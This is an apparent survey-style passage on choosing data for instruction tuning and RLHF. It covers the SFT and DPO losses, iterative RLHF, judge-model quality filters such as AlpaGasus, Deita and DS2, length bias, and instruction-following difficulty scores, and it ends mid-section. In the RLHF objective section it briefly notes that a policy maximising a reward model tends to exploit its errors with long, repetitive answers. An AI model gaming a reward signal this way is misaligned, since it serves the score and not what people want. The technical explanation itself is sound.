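# Choosing data for instruction tuning and for RLHF: response quality filters and prompt selection

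## Instruction tuning, RLHF and where data is chosen

After pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, a language model can continue a text but can't reliably answer a question. Developers then train it further, often using instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate written responses to prompts. In RLHF, the model writes its own responses, and training moves it towards the ones people prefer. Developers choose both prompts and responses for instruction tuning, but only prompts for RLHF, because the model writes new responses in every round.

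In PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of 21 language models, a participant asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. PRISM records GPT-4's answer as the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses this pair to define its notation. The pair also illustrates how differently instruction tuning and RLHF treat a bad response.

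### Instruction tuning

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The model is a policy, that is, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Instruction tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

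Each term is small when the model gives high probability to the next token of the written response, given the prompt and the tokens so far. If the training set pairs the question about South Africa with "Jacob Zuma", minimizing the loss raises the probability of that answer, just as it would for the Ramaphosa answer. The formula doesn't measure whether a response is good or bad, so whoever assembles the data has to judge that. One way to do so is with a response quality filter, a rule that keeps or drops a prompt-response pair based on a score that depends on the response.

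The loss sums over response tokens only. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this prompt masking as a standard implementation detail, meaning that the model reads the prompt but is not trained to predict it. A few experiments suggest that masking is not always best. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight of prompt tokens in the loss. For models trained on short responses, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 did better on tests that call for long answers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and response tokens separate weights, which the usual loss sets to 0 and 1. It argues that a model that learns nothing from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning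 for African Languages* (2025) reports a controlled comparison on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 30,000 synthetic examples. Masking lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7, and from 31.8 to 29.7 without English and French, but this was one pair of runs and the difference was small. The usual loss trains the model to predict only response tokens, which is one reason filters tend to score responses.

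### Preferences, rewards and the RLHF objective

RLHF starts with an annotator comparing two responses to one prompt and marking the better one, which is often far easier than writing an ideal answer. The result is a preference pair, consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A filter for instruction tuning ought to drop the Zuma answer, but it is useful as the rejected response in a preference pair because it gives the model an example to move away from.

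To turn such choices into numbers, most RLHF work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that only the difference between two rewards decides how likely people are to prefer one response:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

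When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other is one half. When the rewards differ by 2, the probability that the higher-reward response is preferred is about 0.88. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore do not determine whether a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another, which matters for any method that ranks prompts by reward.

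A reward model estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on many pairs to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$. The policy then trains against those scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

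where $\rho$ is the distribution from which prompts come and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model with which RLHF began. The second term is a penalty for leaving that starting point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model found unlikely; $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy that maximises it without restraint tends to find its errors, for instance by writing long, repetitive answers that score well and that people dislike.

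This RLHF objective defines what to optimize for a given prompt distribution $\rho$, but it does not specify which prompts $\rho$ should contain.

The classical way to maximise the objective is a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has to generate new responses throughout training and is expensive. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. For a given reward, the best policy under the objective has a known form: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. Solving this for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself, and the rescaling factor depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss on preference pairs:

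$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training on the South African pair widens the margin between the Ramaphosa answer and the Zuma answer, measured against the reference model, but it need not make the preferred answer more probable. Lambert points out that the probabilities of both answers often fall during DPO, with the rejected answer's falling further. In instruction tuning, by contrast, the loss on a pair can fall only if the written response becomes more likely.

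### One round of iterative RLHF

Developers can run DPO offline, training once on pairs collected in advance, often from other models. But as training changes the policy, preferences about the old model's responses become a poor guide to the new model's. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work, in which the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the starting model's came to average more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Iterative RLHF instead collects new pairs from the current policy. Anthropic used versions of it to train Claude, as Meta did for Llama 2.

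The recipe that Dong and colleagues published is open enough to follow in detail. They first instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and then each round went like this:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts at random from a pool of 60,000, which came from six public datasets.
2. Let the current policy write several responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7 (a higher temperature gives more varied text). The paper puts the number of responses at 8 in one place and at 16 in another.
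3. Score every response with a reward model, which stands in for human annotators because those are too expensive. The best and the worst response to a prompt become its preference pair; if the two are identical, the prompt yields nothing.
4. Update the policy with DPO on all the pairs so far, keeping the instruction-tuned model as the reference.
5. Start again with the updated policy. There were three rounds.

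Although step 3 involves a good deal of selection, step 1 draws prompts at random. This random draw is the default in iterative RLHF and the baseline that any method for choosing prompts has to beat. The loop also works with other ways of scoring responses. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer against a known solution or a test, and this verifiable reward replaces the reward model.

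### Where someone can choose

A developer can select data at three points across instruction tuning and RLHF, and has a different amount of information at each.

Before instruction tuning, both the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ are available. A filter can inspect the response, score it, or compute its probability under the model, and training uses the exact text of any pair it keeps.

In RLHF, the responses used for training don't exist until the policy generates them, and the policy changes from round to round. Choosing prompts therefore requires either predicting something about the responses or sampling a few first.

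Once a prompt has candidate responses, annotators still have to judge them, and when labels cost money it helps to choose which comparisons to label. Liu and colleagues treat this as a problem of experimental design. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, the information in a comparison grows with the difference between the two responses' features and with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This product is $0.25$ when the responses are equally likely to win and $0.0475$ when $p = 0.95$, less than a fifth as much. If nearly every annotator would pick the answer "Ramaphosa" over "Zuma", another label adds little to the reward model, however clear the difference in quality. Some methods choose the prompt and the two responses together at this stage, and others also choose the annotator, so this stage can overlap with prompt selection.

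According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, but only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

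### Two meanings of exploration

The literature on RLHF uses the word "exploration" for two activities, and a reader who searches for one will mostly find the other.

Response exploration means seeking unusual or uncertain responses to given prompts. Ordinary sampling relies on the policy's own randomness, so if the policy gives the best response a tiny probability, that response may never come up. Li, Oh and Li (2025) call this approach passive in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. A common remedy is to add a bonus to the training objective to encourage responses the policy would otherwise rarely write. They prove that one popular form of this bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty, because it leads to the same set of policies as training without it, and they propose a corrected bonus that did better in their tests. The prompts still come from a fixed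 distribution $\rho$, as they do in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The best-against-worst pairing of Dong and colleagues is also response exploration.

Prompt exploration means choosing or creating prompts whose responses should teach the policy or the reward model the most. *Not All Prompts Are Equal* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It scores every prompt in a pool by how much room the current policy has to improve on it. A prompt can score low because the policy has already mastered it or because all the sampled responses fail.

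For the question about South Africa, response exploration would look for a third answer unlike the two already collected. Prompt exploration would determine whether to include the question in the next round at all. A system can do both, but progress on one is not evidence about the other. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that selects the responses that should yield the most information. It projects that this, combined with continual updating of the model, could make human feedback up to 1,000 times as efficient as in offline RLHF. The paper leaves prompt selection to future work.

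### The tests

Most of the studies compare their models on a handful of chat benchmarks, and on all of them another language model does the marking.

- AlpacaEval 2 shows a judge model the tested model's answer beside one from GPT-4 Turbo and reports how often the tested model wins. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so the length-controlled (LC) version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.
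- Arena-Hard makes the same kind of comparison against a fixed baseline model, on difficult prompts from users of the website Chatbot Arena.
- MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations that a judge marks from 1 to 10.
- WildBench takes its tasks from real conversations between users and chatbots and gives the judge a checklist for each task.

Dong and colleagues report scores in the typical ranges. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, their model scored 10.2 with instruction tuning alone, 22.5 with offline DPO and 31.3 with iterative DPO. The corresponding scores were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1 on Arena-Hard and 7.69, 8.17 and 8.46 on MT-Bench, so a change of a few tenths on MT-Bench can accompany a large change on the other benchmarks.

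These numbers depend on the judge. The same iterative model scored 31.3 under one configuration of AlpacaEval 2 and 37.2 under another. That difference is larger than many of the gains that papers on data selection report, so comparisons within one study are much safer than comparisons across studies. Raising the score can also worsen results on other tests. Dong and colleagues could raise the length-controlled win rate to 44.84, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly, and they chose to present the lower-scoring model.

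## Response quality as scored by a judge model

The judge models that mark chat benchmarks can also mark training data. In work on instruction tuning, the quality of a response usually means a score $J(x, y)$ that a person or a strong language model gives to the response $y$ after reading the prompt $x$. The judge needs the prompt only to tell whether the response answers it. A filter built on such a score keeps the set

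$$S = \{(x, y) : J(x, y) \ge \tau\}$$

for some cut-off $\tau$. What $J$ rewards depends on what the developer asks the judge to look for. Some studies ask for accuracy and others for helpfulness or detail, and they all call the result quality.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

The belief that a few good responses are enough owes a lot to *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without RLHF. People chose the pairs with the help of simple rules and without a judge model. Stack Exchange supplied 400 pairs, wikiHow 200, a Reddit forum for short fiction 150 and an older collection of language tasks 50. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 responses. From Stack Exchange, they took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer if users' votes gave it at least 10 points.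 They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person and answers that referred to other answers.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as the other model's in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 pairs generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis: a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and instruction tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to answer in.

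The win over Alpaca can't show that careful selection made the difference, because the two training sets also differ in prompts, writers and lengths, and the main experiment has no random baseline. A smaller experiment tests selection more directly. Zhou and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 filtered pairs from Stack Exchange and another on 2,000 unfiltered pairs, then had ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. Some of that gain may come from the filter's minimum length, or from the popular questions that came with the popular answers. In the same setup, training on up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no improvement.

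### AlpaGasus: one judge and one cut-off

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to filter the Alpaca dataset. They gave it the instruction, any accompanying input (such as a sentence to translate) and the response from each pair. They asked it to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5, with the score on the first line and an explanation after it. ChatGPT scored one pair at a time, with no second response for comparison. After looking at the distribution of scores, they set the cut-off at 4.5, which left 9,229 of 52,002 pairs.

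A cut-off of 4.0 would have left about 39,000 pairs. ChatGPT's scores moved in steps of half a point, so roughly 30,000 pairs, more than half of Alpaca, must have scored exactly 4.0. The filter therefore also removed many answers that weren't wrong. For example, one response that scored 4.0 compares commercial banks with investment banks, and the judge's output described it as "mostly accurate" but in need of more specific examples.

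Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 filtered pairs, on all of Alpaca and on 9,000 random pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to prompts from four test sets, reading each pair in both orders because judges tend to prefer the answer in a particular position. The models trained on the filtered pairs beat those trained on the full set and those trained on the random sample. In a human study with 160 prompts, the larger model trained on the filtered pairs won 63 comparisons against the full-data model, tied 64 and lost 33.

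Tests with fixed answers showed smaller differences. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9 with random data, 38.8 with filtered data and 40.9 with the full set, so filtering out 43,000 pairs lowered the score by 2.1 points. On three other tests, of reasoning, reading and coding, the filtered model led the full-data model by less than one point at both sizes. It led the random baseline on all four tests, by between 0.15 and 1.9 points.

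The filter also unintentionally changed the mix of prompts. It kept 85 of the 718 pairs that mention a programming language; at its average rate, it would have kept about 127. Chen and colleagues attribute the model's lack of progress in coding to this. They also found that training on all 9,000 selected pairs worked better than training on random subsets of 3,000 or 6,000 of them. This seems to conflict with LIMA's plateau, though the two studies used different data.

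### Deita: learned scores and a distance rule

ChatGPT tends to give nearly the same score to most examples when it sees them one at a time, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, point out. Their method, Deita, has the judge compare several versions of the same example and then trains small models to reproduce its scores. It works like this:

1. Draw 2,000 pairs at random from Alpaca.
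2. For complexity, have ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times in a row, adding constraints or steps of reasoning. ChatGPT then sees all six versions together, ranks them and scores them. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learns to predict this complexity score $c$ from the prompt alone.
3. For quality, have ChatGPT rewrite each response five times, making it more helpful, deeper and more detailed, and again rank and score the six versions. A second model learns to predict this quality score $q$ from the prompt and the response together.
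4. Compute $s = q \cdot c$ for every pair in the pool and sort the pool by $s$.
5. Go down the list and take each pair unless it is nearly the same as one already taken. Stop at the chosen number, for instance 6,000.

Multiplying the scores penalises a pair that rates highly on only one of them. A perfect answer to a trivial prompt ($q = 5$, $c = 1$) gets 5, while a decent answer to a harder prompt ($q = 4$, $c = 4$) gets 16.

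For step 5, a language model turns each pair into a vector, and $d$ compares that vector with the nearest one among the pairs already taken. The paper calls $d$ a cosine distance and accepts a pair if $d < 0.9$. Read literally, this rule would accept near-duplicates and reject unusual pairs. It does what the paper describes only if $d$ is a cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

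Deita also tested the scores separately. For each rule, it trained a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters on 6,000 pairs chosen by that rule and measured the model on MT-Bench. One pool held 300,000 pairs from the training sets of strong open models, and the other held 100,000 pairs from older and weaker sets. To save money, Deita ran some rules on only 50,000 pairs from each pool.

| Rule for choosing 6,000 pairs | What the rule reads | MT-Bench, stronger pool | MT-Bench, weaker pool |
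|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT scores accuracy directly (50,000 pairs) | prompt and response | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Longest response | response | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Learned quality score (50,000 pairs) | prompt and response | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Learned quality score | prompt and response | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Learned complexity score | prompt | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Direct scoring, the AlpaGasus method, did worse than random selection on both pools. The learned quality score did better, but it only tied with random selection on the 50,000 pairs from the stronger pool. The complexity score, which doesn't use the response, did about as well as the quality score. Selecting a complex prompt also selects its response, so this doesn't prove that the prompts were responsible for the result. It does mean that Deita is only partly a response quality filter. Each figure in the table is a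 single score without a margin of error, so differences of a tenth of a point aren't enough to choose between methods.

With data selected from the stronger pool, Deita's complete method scored 6.46, compared with 5.84 for random selection. Four researchers compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the Deita model's answer in 34% of cases and that of the model trained on randomly selected data in 23%, and called the rest ties.

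### Three hard cases

How well does a judge's score match what one would want from training data? The rated examples that these papers print give some idea.

The judge's score $J(x, y)$ doesn't measure how much a model would learn from an example. ChatGPT gave 5.0 to an Alpaca response that marks "London is the capital of France" as false and names Paris, and it gave the same score to "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance". Both ratings are reasonable, but a pretrained model probably knows both facts already. An accuracy filter is likely to favour easy prompts, because flawless answers to them are common. Difficulty has to be measured separately, for example with Deita's complexity score or with instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which uses the model's own probabilities.

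Some correct but terse answers pass the filter and others don't. In Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written pairs that Chen and colleagues also filtered, one response defines a bicameral legislature as "a legislative body comprised of two separate chambers". The judge's comments identified no mistake but suggested more information or examples, and the response scored 4.0, below the cut-off. "George Washington", given as the name of the first American president, scored 5.0. Short answers seem to pass when the question has only a short answer. The judge doesn't simply reward length, though. It gave a full explanation of why the sky is blue 4.5 and described the text as "somewhat lengthy". Even a response to "Design a company logo" that contained no output scored 2.0.

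Long answers with mistakes are the most worrying case. Liu and colleagues print four responses to a request for the title of a book about a political movement of the 1940s. The first is one sentence with a title. The later ones add praise for the book and its insights, and the third omits the first half of the title. Direct scoring gave all four responses 4.5, while Deita's ranking gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The paper presents this as proof that ranking detects fine differences, but the extra sentences contain almost no information about the movement, so the ranking seems to reflect mostly length. Deita trains its quality scorer on rankings of this kind.

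Judges can often spot a plain factual error. When *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) tested six judge models on responses with various defects, factual errors caused some of the sharpest drops in score. Judges are less reliable when the wrong answer is also the more informative one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. They chose correctly more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but did only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half. Text-only judges may do better, since these judges were partly failing to use the image, but the book example suggests the same weakness. *BiasScope* (2026) lists checking only the conclusion among the known biases of judge models, which would let a filter accept worked solutions that reach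 the right answer by bad reasoning.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

If judges reward length, selecting responses by length alone might also work. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained on LIMA's 1,000 pairs in 46.3% of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%. The model also beat those trained on the full Alpaca set and on the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT had scored highest.

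The longest responses and the highest-scoring ones hardly overlapped. Most of the longest had scored 3.5, below the AlpaGasus cut-off. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model used here, gives higher ratings to longer answers when it compares two models' outputs but applies other criteria when it scores a single training pair. For Alpaca, sorting by length was free and gave a better training set than paying a judge to score accuracy. Deita's results partly agree. On the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses came within 0.02 of choosing by the learned quality score.

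A model trained on long responses writes long answers, and the judge may score those answers higher only because they are long. Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for this.

- They forced the models trained on the full Alpaca set and on the highest-scoring pairs to write at least 150 tokens per answer, which brought them to a similar length. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.
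- They told human raters to ignore length. Out of 425 judgements, 71% favoured that model over the one trained on all of Alpaca. The raters did not compare it with the model trained on the highest-scoring pairs.
- They compared it with LIMA, whose training responses were more than twice as long on average. The two models wrote answers of similar length, and the judges still preferred the one trained on Alpaca's longest responses.

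These checks make it unlikely that judge bias explains the whole result, but length still isn't a reliable rule, because the ranking changes with the model and the test. Llama 2 13B scored 4.80 on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the longest responses, 4.87 when trained on the pairs ChatGPT scored highest, and 5.64 when trained on LIMA. With Mistral 7B, the longest responses gave the best result of the three on AlpacaEval 2 and the worst on MT-Bench. On tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, LIMA was clearly ahead of the longest responses, which did about as well as ChatGPT's highest-scoring pairs. Zhao and colleagues call their rule a baseline that other methods should have to beat, and the results support that claim better than they support the claim that long responses are good ones.

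Later work measures the bias in the judges directly. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* defines length bias as a difference between two accuracies:

$$\text{LB} = \text{Acc}(\text{longer answer is better}) - \text{Acc}(\text{shorter answer is better}).$$

A judge's length bias can be measured as its accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second has a length bias of 25 points. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases has a bias of zero, even if it is often wrong. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judge models' ratings rose with length on every dimension of quality it examined.

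A judge model can also give a high score to a bad training example. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on small sets of high-scoring answers. Ten clean answers raised the model's average score from 8.06 to about 8.85, while high-scoring answers with deliberately inserted biased content gave much smaller gains. When the researchers mixed 50 such answers into 1,000 ordinary Alpaca pairs, the harm nearly disappeared, and the clean and biased versions both scored between 8.73 and 8.79. The test had only 92 questions and relied on a judge model for scoring, so the result is suggestive at best.

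### Errors in the ratings, and attempts to correct them

Judge models also make plain mistakes. One training set includes a question about which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024, with a response denying that anyone shot him. GPT-4 rated the response 5 out of 5, and a human rated it 1. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce DS2, a method that tries to correct ratings without human scores.

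DS2 used three models to rate 300,000 pairs from 0 to 5. The models disagreed considerably. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave most pairs a 3, while GPT-4o mini spread its scores more widely. DS2 describes a judge's errors with a score transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that a pair whose true score is $i$ gets the rating $j$. For a perfect judge, $T$ is the identity matrix.

Nobody knows the true scores, so Pang and colleagues use neighbours. They turn each pair into a vector and assume that a pair and its two nearest neighbours share the same true score. If the judge also errs independently on each of the three, the probability of seeing the ratings $i$, $j$ and $k$ together is

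$$P(i, j, k) = \sum_{s} p_s \, T_{si} \, T_{sj} \, T_{sk},$$

where $p_s$ is the share of pairs whose true score is $s$. Counting how often each combination occurs in the data gives the left-hand side, and solving the equations gives $p$ and $T$. From these, the method estimates how many of the $N_i$ pairs with rating $i$ have the wrong rating:

$$N_i \left(1 - \frac{T_{ii}\, p_i}{P(\text{rating} = i)}\right).$$

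Suppose 4% of the pairs in the pool deserve a 5, and the judge gives a 5 to three quarters of those pairs and to 6% of the pool overall. The fraction of fives that are correct is then $0.75 \times 0.04 / 0.06 = 0.5$, so half are wrong. DS2 picks out the half that agree least with the ratings of neighbouring pairs and replaces them with a score based on the neighbours' ratings. It then selects pairs by corrected score, breaking ties in favour of unusual pairs. Pang and colleagues report that 10,000 pairs chosen this way beat the full 300,000, and that 1,000 of them matched or beat LIMA. These comparisons test the correction and the preference for unusual pairs together.

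DS2 assumes that answers with similar vectors deserve the same rating. This can fail, because two answers that differ only in a date or a name have nearly the same vector, yet one can be right and the other wrong. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their ratings also cover rarity and informativeness, and that averaging over many neighbours smooths out a few violations. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025), which reuses the matrix, spells out a second assumption, that rating errors are independent. This looks harder to defend, because a judge that overrates a padded answer will probably overrate its padded neighbours too. Their ratings then agree, and the method finds nothing to correct. DS2 should therefore be better at removing erratic ratings than at removing a steady bias towards length.

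Inconsistent ratings are a problem for filters with a sharp cut-off. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that a judge's scores for the same response shift with small changes to its instructions, such as the order of the scoring criteria. In one case, adding an example of a 4-point response changed the scores of unrelated responses. About 30,000 Alpaca pairs are half a point below the AlpaGasus cut-off, so raising their scores by half a point would more than quadruple the selected set.

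Judges may also favour text from particular models. *Play Favorites* found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In Alpaca a single model wrote every response, so this bias can't favour one pair over another, but it could in a pool that mixes human and GPT responses, like the weaker of Deita's pools. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that authoritative tone and fluent style also sway judges. Such preferences do less damage in an instruction-tuning filter than in a reward model, because the filter scores a fixed set of responses rather than the outputs of a model being trained to score well.

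A developer can also rewrite a weak response instead of dropping it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses without changing the prompts. This raised Llama 2 7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.16% to 6.00%, although the model's answers became slightly shorter. Choosing the longest responses instead of the highest-scoring ones had raised the win rate by less than half a point.

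## Response difficulty and fit as measured by model probabilities

A judge's score doesn't measure how much the model still has to learn from a pair, but the model's own probabilities give some idea of this. A developer can compute them by running the model over an existing pair, without generating new text or paying for a judge. Two selection methods that use these probabilities seem to conflict, since instruction-following difficulty (IFD) favours pairs that are hard for the model, while GRAPE favours responses to which the model assigns high probability.

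### Instruction-following difficulty

Take the instruction-tuning loss and average it over the $T$ tokens of the response, once with the prompt and once without it:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad L(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define IFD as the ratio of the two:

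$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt is a request to fix the punctuation of a sentence, and the response is the corrected sentence. The loss might be 2.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, because the prompt already contains the words. The IFD is $1.2 / 2.0 = 0.60$. Now suppose the prompt is a request for a story about a lighthouse. The story's loss might also be 2.0 without the prompt but 1.9 with it, because the model predicts most of the words from the earlier part of the story. The IFD is 0.95, so the filter ranks the story higher than the corrected sentence.

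The argument for keeping high ratios is that the model can already follow a prompt that lowers the loss a lot. If the prompt barely helps, the model hasn't yet learned to connect that request with that response. The division corrects for texts that are hard to predict whatever comes before them, such as a list of rare names, which ranking by $L(y \mid x)$ alone would favour. When Li and colleagues tried that ranking, their models did clearly worse than one trained on all of Alpaca.

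A ratio above 1 means that the prompt made the response harder to predict. Extra context should normally help, so the method treats such a response as a mismatch and drops the pair. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the prompts into 100 clusters, draw 10 pairs from each, and train the base model on these 1,000 pairs for one epoch, so that it has some ability to follow instructions.
2. Compute the IFD of every pair with this briefly trained model.
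3. Drop the pairs above 1 and keep those with the highest remaining scores, for instance 5% of the dataset.
4. Train the final model on the selected pairs.

The warm-up in step 1 helped, but 10% of Alpaca selected without it still gave a better model than the full set. The benefit of the warm-up levelled off at about 300 pairs. In later experiments with Llama 2, Li and colleagues scored the data directly with the base model.

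Human raters compared two LLaMA 7B models, one trained on 5% of Alpaca and the other on all of it. The model trained on 5% won on 49 of 100 prompts, tied on 25 and lost on 26. The win rate on the original AlpacaEval rose from 26.5 to 34.7 with the smaller set, but the MMLU score fell from 41.7 to 36.5, a larger drop than with AlpaGasus. On WizardLM, a set of 70,000 pairs with more complex prompts, the advantage mostly disappeared. A model trained on the top 10% won 37 comparisons against the full-data model and lost 31, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 62.0 to 61.4. Models trained on random samples of Alpaca did worse than the model trained on the full set, and models trained on pairs with low IFD did worst.

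The two ends of the ranking contain very different kinds of request. In the top 5% of Alpaca, the most common requests were to write a story (119 pairs), generate a story (98) and generate a list (66). In the bottom 5%, they were to rewrite a sentence (155) and edit a sentence (89). Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that a request for an edit contains most of the words of its answer, so the loss falls however hard the edit is. In either case, a score computed on response tokens partly sorts prompts by type of task.

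The ratio also doesn't measure whether a response is true. Suppose two answers to the same question each have a loss of 2.0 without the prompt. If the model has learned the correct answer, the prompt might lower the loss to 1.2 for that answer and 1.7 for the wrong one. Their ratios are then 0.60 and 0.85, so selecting for high IFD favors the wrong answer.

### Small models as scorers

Scoring a large dataset with the model to be trained is slow. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, could choose data for Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

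*Superfiltering* also changes the formula. It divides perplexities, and perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so the score becomes

$$\text{IFD}_{\text{PPL}}(x, y) = \frac{e^{L(y \mid x)}}{e^{L(y)}} = e^{\,L(y \mid x) - L(y)}.$$

With the ratio of perplexities, the punctuation pair scores 0.45 instead of 0.60, and the lighthouse story 0.90 instead of 0.95. The cut-off at 1 means the same under both formulas, but the order of pairs can change. If the loss of a third response falls from 0.48 to 0.40, its ratio of losses is 0.83, well below the story's 0.95, but its ratio of perplexities is 0.92, slightly above the story's 0.90. Scores from papers that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

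GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B ranked the pairs in a similar order. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, and 0.80 on WizardLM. The models agreed less at the top of the ranking, which is the only part a filter uses. Their top 5% had 28%, 24% and 42% of pairs in common, respectively, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

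The more important evidence comes from training. GPT-4 compared models trained on parts of Alpaca with one trained on all of it, and Li and colleagues summarise the outcome as a winning score:

$$1 + \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

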